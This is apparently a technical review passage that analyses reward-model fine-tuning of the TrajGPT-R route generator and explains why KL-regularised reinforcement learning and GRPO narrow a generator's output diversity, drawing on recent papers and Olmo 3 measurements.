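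*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) concluded that Decision Transformer is much better than plain imitation when rewards are sparse and the data are poor. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) added imitation of only the best trajectories to that comparison, and it averaged 78.2 on nine simulated movement datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer. They argue that a single final reward only identifies which trajectories are good, which a filter can also do. Recorded car trips all count as good, so a filter would have nothing to remove.

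### Memory and credit assignment

Wang and colleagues also justify the reward model by citing *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which used two mazes to separate memory from credit assignment. In both, an agent walks down a long corridor and must turn towards a goal at the end. In the first maze, it sees the goal's position at the start and only has to remember it. In the second, it must first step the other way to look, and that step helps only at the final turn. Transformers solved the first maze at lengths of up to 1,500 steps but failed the second at 250. At around 100 steps, they still did better than LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network.

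This only weakly supports TrajGPT-R's design. Ni and colleagues tested small transformers that learned by trial and error from value estimates, not return-conditioned models. TrajGPT, the pretrained model, learns by imitation, which gives it a correct answer at every link, so it doesn't need to assign credit back from the end of the trip. The proposed remedy also relies on a learned value function, as did the agents that failed in the second maze.

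### A reward learned from past trips

The reward model adapts inverse Q-learning, which Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) introduced in *IQ-Learn*. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking exit a plus the discounted value of the rest of the trip. The method assumes that drivers choose exits with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

and the sum runs over all exits. The same function also implies a reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount. Training therefore needs to find only Q, by maximising

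J(Q) = E_trips[φ(Q(s, a) − γV(s′))] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)]

The first term raises the implied reward of the moves that drivers made, and the concave function φ limits this increase. The second term lowers the value of the starting states, which stops Q from rising for all exits at once.

TrajGPT-R splits Q into two parts. The first takes the current link, origin, destination and departure time as input. The second replaces the current link with the driver's ID and adds a personal bonus to each exit. Because the second part does not take the vehicle's location as input, exit 1 gets the same bonus throughout a trip. This could represent a preference for one direction on a grid, but on a road network exit 1 may be a motorway at one junction and an alley at the next. The bonus therefore seems unable to capture the preference for smoother roads that Wang and colleagues give as an example.

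TrajGPT-R also uses Q as the reward for each step, without subtracting γV(s′). Q already includes future rewards, so adding it up along a trip counts the same reward several times. For example, with an ordinary value function, γ = 0.9 and a single reward of 1 on the last link, the Q-values add up to 2.71 for a three-link trip and 4.10 for a five-link trip. Using Q(s, a) − V(s) would have avoided the problem, because it equals r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is potential-based shaping and leaves the best policy unchanged.

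### From reward to update

Generalised advantage estimation uses a critic to turn these rewards into an advantage Aₜ for each step. With the discount of 0.9, a reward 50 links ahead has 0.5% of its original weight.

Wang and colleagues first wrote down the usual objective with a KL penalty, but found training more stable when they kept the imitation loss L and added a small reward term:

maximise 0.02 × E[Aₜ] − L

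With a weight of 0.02, the imitation term mostly determines the generator's choices unless the advantages are large. Suppose drivers take exit A 60% of the time and exit B 40%, and B's advantage is one unit higher. The objective is highest when the generator chooses B 40.5% of the time. Raising B's share to 50% would take an advantage gap of 20 units. For small gaps, the solution is close to a tilted distribution with β = 1/0.02 = 50, centred on the drivers' behaviour rather than the reference model. Wang and colleagues do not report the typical size of their advantages, so the strength of the reward term is unknown.

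The objective also takes its states from stored trips and samples only the next exit from the generator. As written, it lacks a main benefit of training on complete outputs, which is that the generator can learn to recover from its own wrong turns. Wang and colleagues list compounding errors on very long trips as an unsolved problem.

### Results in three cities

The Toyota dataset has 295,488 trips by private vehicles in Tokyo in late 2021. T-Drive has 367,852 trips by Beijing taxis from one week in 2008, on a grid of 1 km cells. The Porto dataset has over 700,000 taxi trips from 2013 and 2014. Wang and colleagues generated 5,000 trips for each city and compared the pretrained model with two fine-tuned versions, one trained by DPO and the other with the reward model.

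Jaccard similarity is the number of links that two trips share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two ten-link trips with seven links in common score 7/13, or 0.54. Unigram entropy, in bits, measures how evenly the generated trips spread over the links or cells. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often generated and real trips use each link, and is zero when the frequencies match exactly.

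| | Pretrained | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, Toyota | 0.390 | 0.499 | 0.524 |
| Jaccard, T-Drive | 0.617 | 0.612 | 0.635 |
| Jaccard, Porto | 0.319 | 0.337 | 0.522 |
| Unigram entropy, Toyota | 14.07 | 14.44 | 14.85 |
| Unigram entropy, T-Drive | 8.06 | 8.49 | 8.57 |
| Unigram entropy, Porto | 8.13 | 8.06 | 10.13 |
| Divergence, Toyota | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Divergence, T-Drive | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
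| Divergence, Porto | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.013 |

The reward-model version has the highest Jaccard similarity and entropy in all three cities. Its lead over DPO is large in Porto and small elsewhere. The entropy gain in Porto is equivalent to using about 1,120 cells equally often instead of 280. More entropy is an improvement only if real trips are equally varied, and Wang and colleagues do not report the entropy of the real data. However, the divergence fell in Toyota and Porto, so the wider spread brought the generated trips closer to real road use there. It did not change on T-Drive.

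Unigram entropy pools all 5,000 trips, so a generator that produced only one route for each origin and destination could still score well. Wang and colleagues also report the entropy of pairs of consecutive links. Subtracting the unigram entropy from the pair entropy gives a rough estimate of how uncertain the next link is given the current one. Between the pretrained and reward-model versions, this estimate fell from 0.34 bits to about zero on Toyota, from 1.81 to 1.65 on T-Drive and from 1.04 to 0.62 in Porto. The trips covered more of each city, but individual moves apparently became more predictable. Part of the drop may come from sample size, since estimating entropy from 5,000 trips understates it more for pairs than for single links.

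A simple Markov baseline casts some doubt on the T-Drive figures. It has an entropy of 3.66 bits and a divergence of 0.007, against 8.06 bits and 0.005 for the pretrained model. If two distributions over 13,433 cells are both this close to the real one, their entropies can differ by at most about 4 bits, but these differ by 4.4. Either the entropy and divergence were computed on different samples, or one of the numbers is wrong.

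### Reward or more imitation

Fine-tuning with the reward model also continues training on the imitation loss, so either the reward or the extra imitation training could have produced the gains. Because the reward has a small weight, the extra training is hard to rule out as the cause, especially for a gain as large as Porto's. If the pretrained model had not finished learning, further imitation alone would have improved it.

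The missing control is a run that continues training the pretrained model by imitation alone, with the weight on the advantage set to zero and the same trips, learning rate and number of updates. If that run also reached about 0.52 in Porto, extra imitation would explain the gain, but if it stayed near 0.32, the reward term would explain it. The appendix lists learning rates, batch sizes and network sizes, but it does not include this run, the number of updates in either phase, or results from repeated training. The DPO version cannot serve as the control because it uses a different loss.

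There is a theoretical reason to doubt that the reward adds much. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that imitation is itself a special case of inverse Q-learning. Remove the discount and let φ(x) = x. For one trip, the objective is then

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀) = Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

because V is zero once the trip has ended. The right-hand side is the log-probability that imitation maximises. In this case, the reward model learns from the same trips by the same criterion as the generator.

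TrajGPT-R uses a discount and a concave φ, so the equivalence is not exact. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that one choice of φ gives the imitation loss plus a penalty that ties each step's probability to the values before and after it. On language tasks, training with this loss matched or beat plain imitation with the same data. On routes, however, Wang and colleagues' baseline that used inverse Q-learning alone did much worse than the pretrained generator, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.236 on Toyota compared with 0.390.

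A reward inferred from demonstrations can improve a model that has already been trained to imitate them. Li and colleagues scored each token by how much its log-probability had risen during the second half of imitation training. With four base models, further training by reinforcement learning on that score gave better results on instruction-following tests than imitation alone.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) came closer to ruling out extra imitation as the cause. The researchers chose their imitation checkpoint by its loss on held-out data and then stopped training on the demonstrated answers. A reward learned from those demonstrations raised the model's win rate against the original from 79.0% to 85.8%. The reward used a larger model's helpfulness and safety scores, which were not in the demonstrations, but training directly on those scores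 gave a win rate of only 73.8%. In both studies the generator wrote complete responses during reward training, which TrajGPT-R's objective does not require.

### The explanation for long routes

Wang and colleagues report that the reward-model version follows long real routes more closely, which they attribute to better credit assignment. Their evidence is a set of maps of selected trips with more than 50 links. They do not break down the similarity scores by trip length.

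A small gain in accuracy at each link, from any cause, compounds over a trip as it does over the sub-steps of a long task, so long routes could improve without better credit assignment. If accuracy rises from 97% to 98% and errors are independent, the share of trips reproduced exactly rises from 74% to 82% at ten links and from 22% to 36% at 50. With a discount of 0.9, the reward also probably carried little information across 50 links. Comparing the model's similarity scores with those of the imitation-only control at each trip length would show whether the reward helps long routes in particular.

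## Why reward training can narrow what a generator produces

Reward fine-tuning usually reduces the variety of a generator's outputs. Developers want some of this narrowing, because the lost outputs include failures. The harmful part is mode collapse, in which probability concentrates on a few kinds of output although others are just as good. It can happen because the optimum of the objective is narrow, because training narrows the generator before it gets near the optimum, or because the reward model scores one style higher among equally good outputs. A better training algorithm would help only with the second of these causes.

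### What the optimum keeps

In the tilted distribution, the constant Z cancels when we divide the probabilities of two outputs:

log( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their analysis on this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The last term is zero when two outputs have equal rewards, so their probability ratio stays at its reference value for every β. If two outputs instead have equal reference probabilities but rewards that differ by 0.1, the higher-reward output is 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common value, it is about 10⁴³ times as likely.

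Learned reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, even when people consider them equally good. If a model scores two such answers at 0.80 and 0.90, the difference of 0.1 is a scoring error, but the optimum at β = 0.01 almost never produces the lower-scoring answer.

Pass/fail rewards give all correct answers exactly the same reward. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer, A, a probability of 0.09, another correct answer, B, 0.01, and failures 0.90. Perfect training removes the failures and leaves A with 0.9 and B with 0.1. Total entropy falls sharply if there were many kinds of failure. With 90 different wrong answers at 0.01 each, it drops from 4.41 nats to 0.33, equivalent to going from about 82 equally likely outputs to 1.4. But A is still nine times as likely as B, and B is ten times as likely as before. The chance of seeing B at least once in 16 samples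 rises from 15% to 81%. A fall in total entropy is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse.

Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, see a problem even here, because under the penalty a rare correct answer's probability rises only in proportion to its starting value. They cite a theorem that a correct answer can exceed a given probability threshold after training only if it already exceeded that threshold under the reference model. This cannot hold for all thresholds, since B in the example above rises past every threshold between 1% and 10%. The theorem assumes a threshold too low for the training samples to detect, so it applies only to answers that would almost never appear in training.

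### Why neither direction of KL guarantees coverage

A generator that maximises reward without a penalty term produces only the top-scoring sequences. Korbak and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the objective, because putting any probability on a slightly worse sequence lowers the expected reward. They list reports of less fluent or more repetitive output after reward training in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. They also consider the objection that a user who wants one translation needs only the best one. They reply that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

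Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this claim formally: if the reference model gives every action a nonzero probability, the penalised optimum does too, so it cannot be deterministic. This is true but offers little protection in practice, because a probability as low as one in 22,000 would satisfy it.

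The strength of the penalty matters more. Two outputs with different rewards are equally likely at the optimum only if

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β log( π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) )

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output earns a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one earns 1.0, with reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The optimal policy makes the two equally likely when the KL penalty weight β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. It favours the common output at β = 0.15 and the rarer, higher-reward one at β = 0.10. With many outputs of differing quality and rarity, no single β makes them all equally likely.

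Some researchers have tried to improve coverage by penalising the forward divergence KL(π₀ ‖ π) in place of the usual reverse one. The idea comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If a single bell curve has to approximate two separate peaks, minimising the reverse KL fits one peak and minimising the forward KL spreads the curve over both. A large generator can represent both peaks, so this contrast largely disappears, and what matters is the target that each penalty creates. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum with a forward penalty is

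π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so A still outnumbers B by nine to one.

When rewards differ, the forward KL penalty reduces the probability of lower-reward outputs less than the reverse penalty does at the same β. Suppose there are only two outputs, equally likely under the reference model, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.01, the lower-reward output keeps 4.8% of the probability under the forward penalty and 0.005% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001, it keeps only about 0.5% even under the forward penalty. The first version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concluded that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version is more cautious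 and lists the type of penalty among the factors that jointly determine the target distribution.

The title's claim is too strong for pass/fail rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. The nine-to-one optimum does not meet this definition, but its imbalance comes from the reference model, and a balanced reference model would give a balanced optimum.

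Removing the reverse penalty does not solve the problem either. Lee and colleagues argue that this penalty also keeps training stable, and that without it the generator can overfit to sparse rewards. They also find that a forward penalty can move probability to outputs that earn no reward.

### How training amplifies the more common answer

A generator may never reach the optimum, and the route it takes can be narrower than the destination. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this in a model with a single choice among a fixed set of outcomes. Each outcome i has its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and its probability pᵢ is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all outcomes. The objective is the expected reward, with no penalty. Its slope with respect to zᵢ is pᵢaᵢ, where the advantage aᵢ is the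 outcome's reward minus the current average reward. If training follows this slope in very small steps, then

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

In Sinha and colleagues' theorem, the push on an outcome is multiplied by its probability, because training updates an outcome as often as it samples it. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger push and becomes more common still. They conclude that collapse onto a small set of outcomes is inevitable, even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise.

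When two outcomes have equal rewards, the more likely one receives a larger update only if some other outcome has a lower reward. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. The equation is correct, but Sinha and colleagues state the conclusion too strongly because they don't require a lower-reward outcome.

Return to the example with two correct answers, and let f be the probability of failure. The average reward is 1 − f, so A and B both have an advantage of f, and the theorem gives

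d/dt log(p_A/p_B) = f (p_A − p_B)

The more common answer does pull ahead, but the pull weakens as failures disappear. Failures themselves shrink at the rate

df/dt = −f² [ (p_A + p_B)² + p_A² + p_B² ]

Once A dominates, the bracket is close to 2, so f falls roughly as 1/(2t). The drift in the log-ratio is then also about 1/(2t), so the ratio grows like the square root of training time. The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows much more slowly than the exponential divergence Sinha and colleagues describe.

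The whole path can be calculated exactly because exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant. The table starts from the reference model in the example. Its last column gives B's probability at the KL-penalised optimum, with β chosen to give the same success rate.

| Success rate | Ratio of A to B | Probability of B | B at the penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (start) | 9 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
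| 50% | 25 | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 73 | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| 99% | 238 | 0.41% | 9.9% |
| 99.9% | 755 | 0.13% | 10.0% |

B first becomes more likely, because it gains some of the probability that failures lose, then declines as A displaces it. Once the generator succeeds 90% of the time, B is already more than seven times rarer than at the penalised optimum. Stopping at 90% avoids most of the later loss. Each further tenfold cut in failures roughly triples that ratio and takes about ten times as long as the one before.

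In large groups, GRPO follows the same path at a different speed, because it divides all of a prompt's advantages by the same standard deviation. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives a similar drift for GRPO, η A⁺ K (p₁ − p₂), where η is the learning rate, A⁺ the advantage of a correct answer and K the group size. The paper concludes that the drift keeps accelerating as the gap p₁ − p₂ widens. That would require A⁺ to stay constant, but in large groups it equals √(f/(1 − f)), where f is the failure rate, so it goes to zero as failures disappear.

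A KL penalty changes where this process ends. It turns the reward of each outcome into rᵢ − β log(pᵢ/π₀ᵢ), which is equal for all outcomes at the tilted distribution. The advantages are then zero and the drift stops, with A and B at a ratio of nine to one. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as only opposing the collapse, which is fair early on when β is small. At the table's 90% row, with β = 0.01, the penalty's opposing effect on the ratio is about 20 times weaker than the reward's effect. A run could therefore become much narrower than its optimum and stop before the penalty had restored the balance.

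The multiplier can also delay learning when one answer is clearly better. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with exact gradients and three actions. When the best action started at 5% and a weaker action at 1%, training came close to the optimum within 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, training first moved towards the weaker action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

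All these results depend on how an update changes the probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, assume that each outcome's probability grows in proportion to its advantage. This removes the extra factor of pᵢ, so the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at a rate equal to their difference in reward. Under GRPO, the ratio between two correct answers' probabilities therefore does not drift systematically. The abstract of Sinha and colleagues' paper describes this rule, but their theorem uses the one with the extra factor. Neither rule is exact for a real generator, because its outputs share parameters and training on one prompt also changes the answers to others.

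Some evidence suggests that real training favours common answers. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked the correct samples for each prompt by their probability and found that GRPO was more likely to reinforce the high-probability ones. Sinha and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy on a grid where 35 routes led to one goal and 7 to another, with equal rewards for both. The policy reached both goals early in training but later reached the first nearly every time, despite a bonus for random choices. If such a bonus rewards variety among routes, it favours the first goal by five to one, so the result does not isolate the effect of the expected-reward objective.

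### Chance in small groups

Sampling noise can unbalance correct answers that start out equally likely. Suppose A and B are two such answers, and a group contains four correct samples, each either A or B. The chance of an even split is three in eight, and with any other split, training raises the probability of the answer that was sampled more often.

Lochab and colleagues simulated this narrowing with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and 300 GRPO updates. When the correct outputs started with equal probabilities, each of the five runs collapsed onto one of them. One output dominated in three runs, and the other two dominated in one run each. When the correct outputs started at a ratio of 4:2:1, the one that was initially most likely always dominated, and the entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum. The success rate stayed high in every case, so a reward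 curve would not have shown the loss of diversity.

Rare answers face the additional risk that a group contains none of them. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of G samples produces an update without including a particular correct answer. If the success rate is p and the answer's own probability is τ, the chance is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

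The first term is the chance that the answer is absent. The other two remove groups that are all successes or all failures. For answer B, with p = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the results are:

| Group size | 2 | 8 | 24 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update without B | 16% | 49% | 71% | 52% | 8% |

Very small groups rarely produce an update, so they rarely miss B during one, and very large groups usually include B. About 86% of the updates from groups of eight do not include B. Plyusov and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible outputs, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct output rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct outputs lost probability. They warn that the worst group size in the simulation does not predict the worst one for a language model.

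These misses do not add to the average drift, because the expected update already includes both the misses and the large boost B usually receives when it is sampled. But repeated misses can make B so rare that it is unlikely to recover. At a probability of 0.1%, B appears in only 0.8% of groups of eight, so a training run that visits the prompt ten times has about an 8% chance of sampling it. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible. B could in principle return through a lucky sample or through training on related prompts, but this is unlikely in a short run.

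Under the growth rule that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use, only chance changes the relative probabilities of equally correct answers under GRPO. This resembles genetic drift, in which a gene can spread through a small population without any advantage. With no trend in either direction, an answer's chance of eventually displacing the others equals its current share of the correct probability, which is 10% for B. Larger batches slow the process because the random steps shrink with the square root of the batch size. In their model the noise continues indefinitely, whereas GRPO makes no update once every sample in a group succeeds. Random drift should therefore matter most on prompts where some failures persist.

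### Annotators' taste for familiar text

Even perfect optimisation with a well-chosen β can narrow the generator if the reward favours conventional outputs. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge easily read text as more truthful and of higher quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators carry these tendencies into preference data, and they call the result typicality bias. A reward model that accurately predicts the annotators' choices will also learn this bias.

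They use a pretrained model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

plus a noise term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the tilted distribution gives an optimum proportional to

π₀(y)^γ exp( r_true(y)/β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two outputs have equal true quality, the ratio of their probabilities is now the reference ratio raised to the power γ. At γ = 2, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. A smaller β makes this worse, because the familiarity term is part of the reward and the penalty limits it less.

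Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. Annotators tended to rate the more predictable one as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one pretrained model to measure predictability and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

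These values must be converted before they go into the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token equals about 0.006 for the whole response. At β = 0.1, γ would be 1.06, and a nine-to-one ratio would become about ten to one. At β = 0.01, γ would be 1.57, and the ratio would become about 31 to one. The bias is therefore small under a strong penalty and substantial under a weak one, assuming that the fitted rewards and the training rewards are on the same scale.

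Part of the measured preference for likely text may reflect real quality. Pairs matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organisation, and clear writing is often more predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text quality falls at both ends of the likelihood range, so some preference for likely text is reasonable. But the linear term α log π₀(y) keeps rising with likelihood, so it would still reward the blandest text most.

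*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more preferences does not remove a bias that most annotators share. Replacing the annotators with a language model may not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that earlier work traced model judges' apparent preference for their own writing to a preference for text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A program that checks only the final answer does not reward predictable text, so typicality bias mainly affects training on learned rewards.

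### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can use the ratio formula to identify which cause narrowed a generator's output. They choose two kinds of output for the same prompt that people judge equally good, such as two valid ways to solve a problem. They then count how often each kind appears in samples from the reference model and from the trained generator, and compare the average scores that the reward model gives each kind.

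If the scores are equal and the ratio has not changed, any imbalance comes from the reference model. If the scores are equal but the ratio has grown, training caused the growth, since the ratio would be unchanged at the optimum. In the earlier example, a ratio of 73 to one at a 90% success rate would be clear evidence of this. If the scores differ, the reward model rates one output above the other where people do not, and the log-ratio at the optimum shifts by the score gap divided by β. Any change beyond that comes from training.

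The counts must be of kinds of output rather than exact sequences, because a long answer almost never appears twice word for word. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least once an answer that has a probability of 1%, and several times more to estimate its ratio to a common answer.

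## Measured effects on diversity

Researchers can measure diversity by counting kinds of output if they can list the kinds in advance. They usually can't do this for stories, summaries and opinions, so they compute a diversity score from the outputs instead. The choice of score matters because the same training can increase one form of diversity and reduce another.

### What diversity scores measure

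Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguished per-input diversity, which compares several outputs for the same prompt, from across-input diversity, which compares single outputs from many prompts. A model with one fixed answer for each prompt has no per-input diversity but can have high across-input diversity. A model that writes everything in the same style loses across-input diversity as well.

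Scores also differ in what they compare. A lexical score counts distinct runs of words, usually adjusted for length because longer texts repeat more. A semantic score uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each output into a vector, then averages the distance between pairs. A logical score uses a model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and more contradictions mean a higher score. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in next-token predictions from variety in complete outputs and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so next-token entropy is a poor substitute for comparing complete outputs.

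The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different outputs a set contains. For K outputs, fill a K × K table with the similarity of each pair, divide every entry by K, and find the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K, which add up to 1. The score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

A set of 16 identical outputs scores 1, and a set of 16 with nothing in common scores 16. A set with four copies each of four unrelated outputs scores 4. If every pair in a set of 16 outputs has a similarity of 0.9, the set scores about 1.8.

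All these scores count mistakes as variety. Where a program can check the answers, researchers can compute the same score twice, once for all outputs and once for only the correct ones. If training lowers the average distance by 0.20 among all outputs and by 0.05 among correct ones, a quarter of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest comes from removing errors.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared a pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3, with a version trained to reason before answering, using 16 stories per prompt, and found that scores moved in opposite directions.

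| Stories for the same prompt | Pretrained | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical score | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Semantic distance | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | about 2.6 |

The trained model's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. Repeated phrases within a single story also lower the lexical score, so the pretrained model's 0.23 may partly reflect repetitive text. A language-model judge preferred the trained model's stories more than 97% of the time, so quality rose while semantic variety fell.

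### Summaries before and after RLHF

In an early systematic study, Kirk and colleagues compared the stages of RLHF. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons. They then trained the generator with PPO and a KL weight of 0.05. As an alternative to PPO, they used best-of-16 selection with the same reward model.

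The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's in both wording and meaning, but the logical diversity score barely changed. Across different posts, the RLHF model's summaries were also less varied, but the difference was much smaller. Both patterns held in a second model family, OPT, at a range of sizes.

Best-of-16's across-input diversity in wording and meaning was similar to or higher than SFT's, so the reward model alone does not explain RLHF's loss of diversity. The comparison doesn't show that PPO caused the loss either, because best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats from the model it samples from, while PPO can move much further. That distance may matter more than the algorithm. GPT-4 ranked best-of-16 highest for quality, followed by RLHF and then SFT, so good summaries did not require RLHF's narrower output, although best-of-16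 needs 16 samples for every request.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but it also lowered per-input diversity. The tilted distribution approaches the reference model as β grows, so a strong enough penalty should have restored diversity. One possible explanation is that these runs ended far from their optimum.

Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in diversity. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the diversity scores suit outputs of about a sentence, while RLHF models write longer replies. The result is therefore weak evidence that diversity did not fall.

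### Olmo 3 stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues could separate the training stages more finely because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint after each one. The Think line began with SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line started from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and trained on about 2.2 million examples from more sources, without reasoning traces, before its own DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model.

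The table gives the change in semantic distance at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss came before any reinforcement learning. The Instruct line's SFT stage raised diversity from 38% of the original level in its starting checkpoint to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this increase to broader data. The two datasets also differ in format and content, and no run changed only the number of sources, so breadth is a likely but unproven cause.

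The reinforcement learning stage used the same method in both lines but had opposite effects. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little diversity left to lose, while Instruct still had some. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this stage alone removed 37% of Instruct's original diversity. These runs used verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, so they do not directly test training against a learned reward model. The DPO stage is a closer comparison because it learns from preferences.

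RL-Zero's 93% also needs careful interpretation. Its models solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think. Their stories beat the pretrained model's in only about half of comparisons. Reward training had changed these models little on such tasks, so it is less surprising that they kept their variety.

Within RL-Zero, the model rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of its diversity on average, the code models kept 88%, and the mathematics models fell in between. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards narrow the output more. There were only one or two models per reward type, so the ordering could also reflect how long or how successfully each model trained.

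The number of good answers a task allows did not predict how much diversity was lost. In the Think line, SFT removed 64% of the diversity on GSM8K, where one method usually dominates. The finished Think model had lost 63% on stories and 78% on PRISM, a set of questions about contested values. The same percentage loss harms users far more on stories and values, where many answers are good.

Karouzos and colleagues turned off the Think models' reasoning at generation time by giving them an empty reasoning block. This lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers but left semantic diversity about as low as before. All the scores exclude the reasoning text, so the models may still have reached similar answers through varied reasoning.

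### Variety among correct answers

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the lost semantic diversity was narrowing among correct outputs.

| Task | Share of the loss among correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

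The HumanEval figure may understate the loss of diversity, because a general text embedding can miss differences between two programs for the same task. When Karouzos and colleagues compared program structure instead, Think's correct HumanEval solutions looked alike, with an average distance of 0.53. They contrast this with 0.89 for the pretrained model, but that number comes from MBPP, a different benchmark.

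Similar samples tend to be right or wrong together, which limits methods that combine several attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers as the final one (majority voting) raises the pretrained model's GSM8K accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, but Think started at 93% and had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between two models that each solve about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting raised an RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points. It raised the accuracy of Think with its reasoning turned off by 7 points, and that model had half as much variety among its correct answers.

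On HumanEval, Think solved more problems than Instruct on the first attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%), but Instruct solved more within 16 attempts (98.2% vs. 95.7%).

### The pass@k dispute

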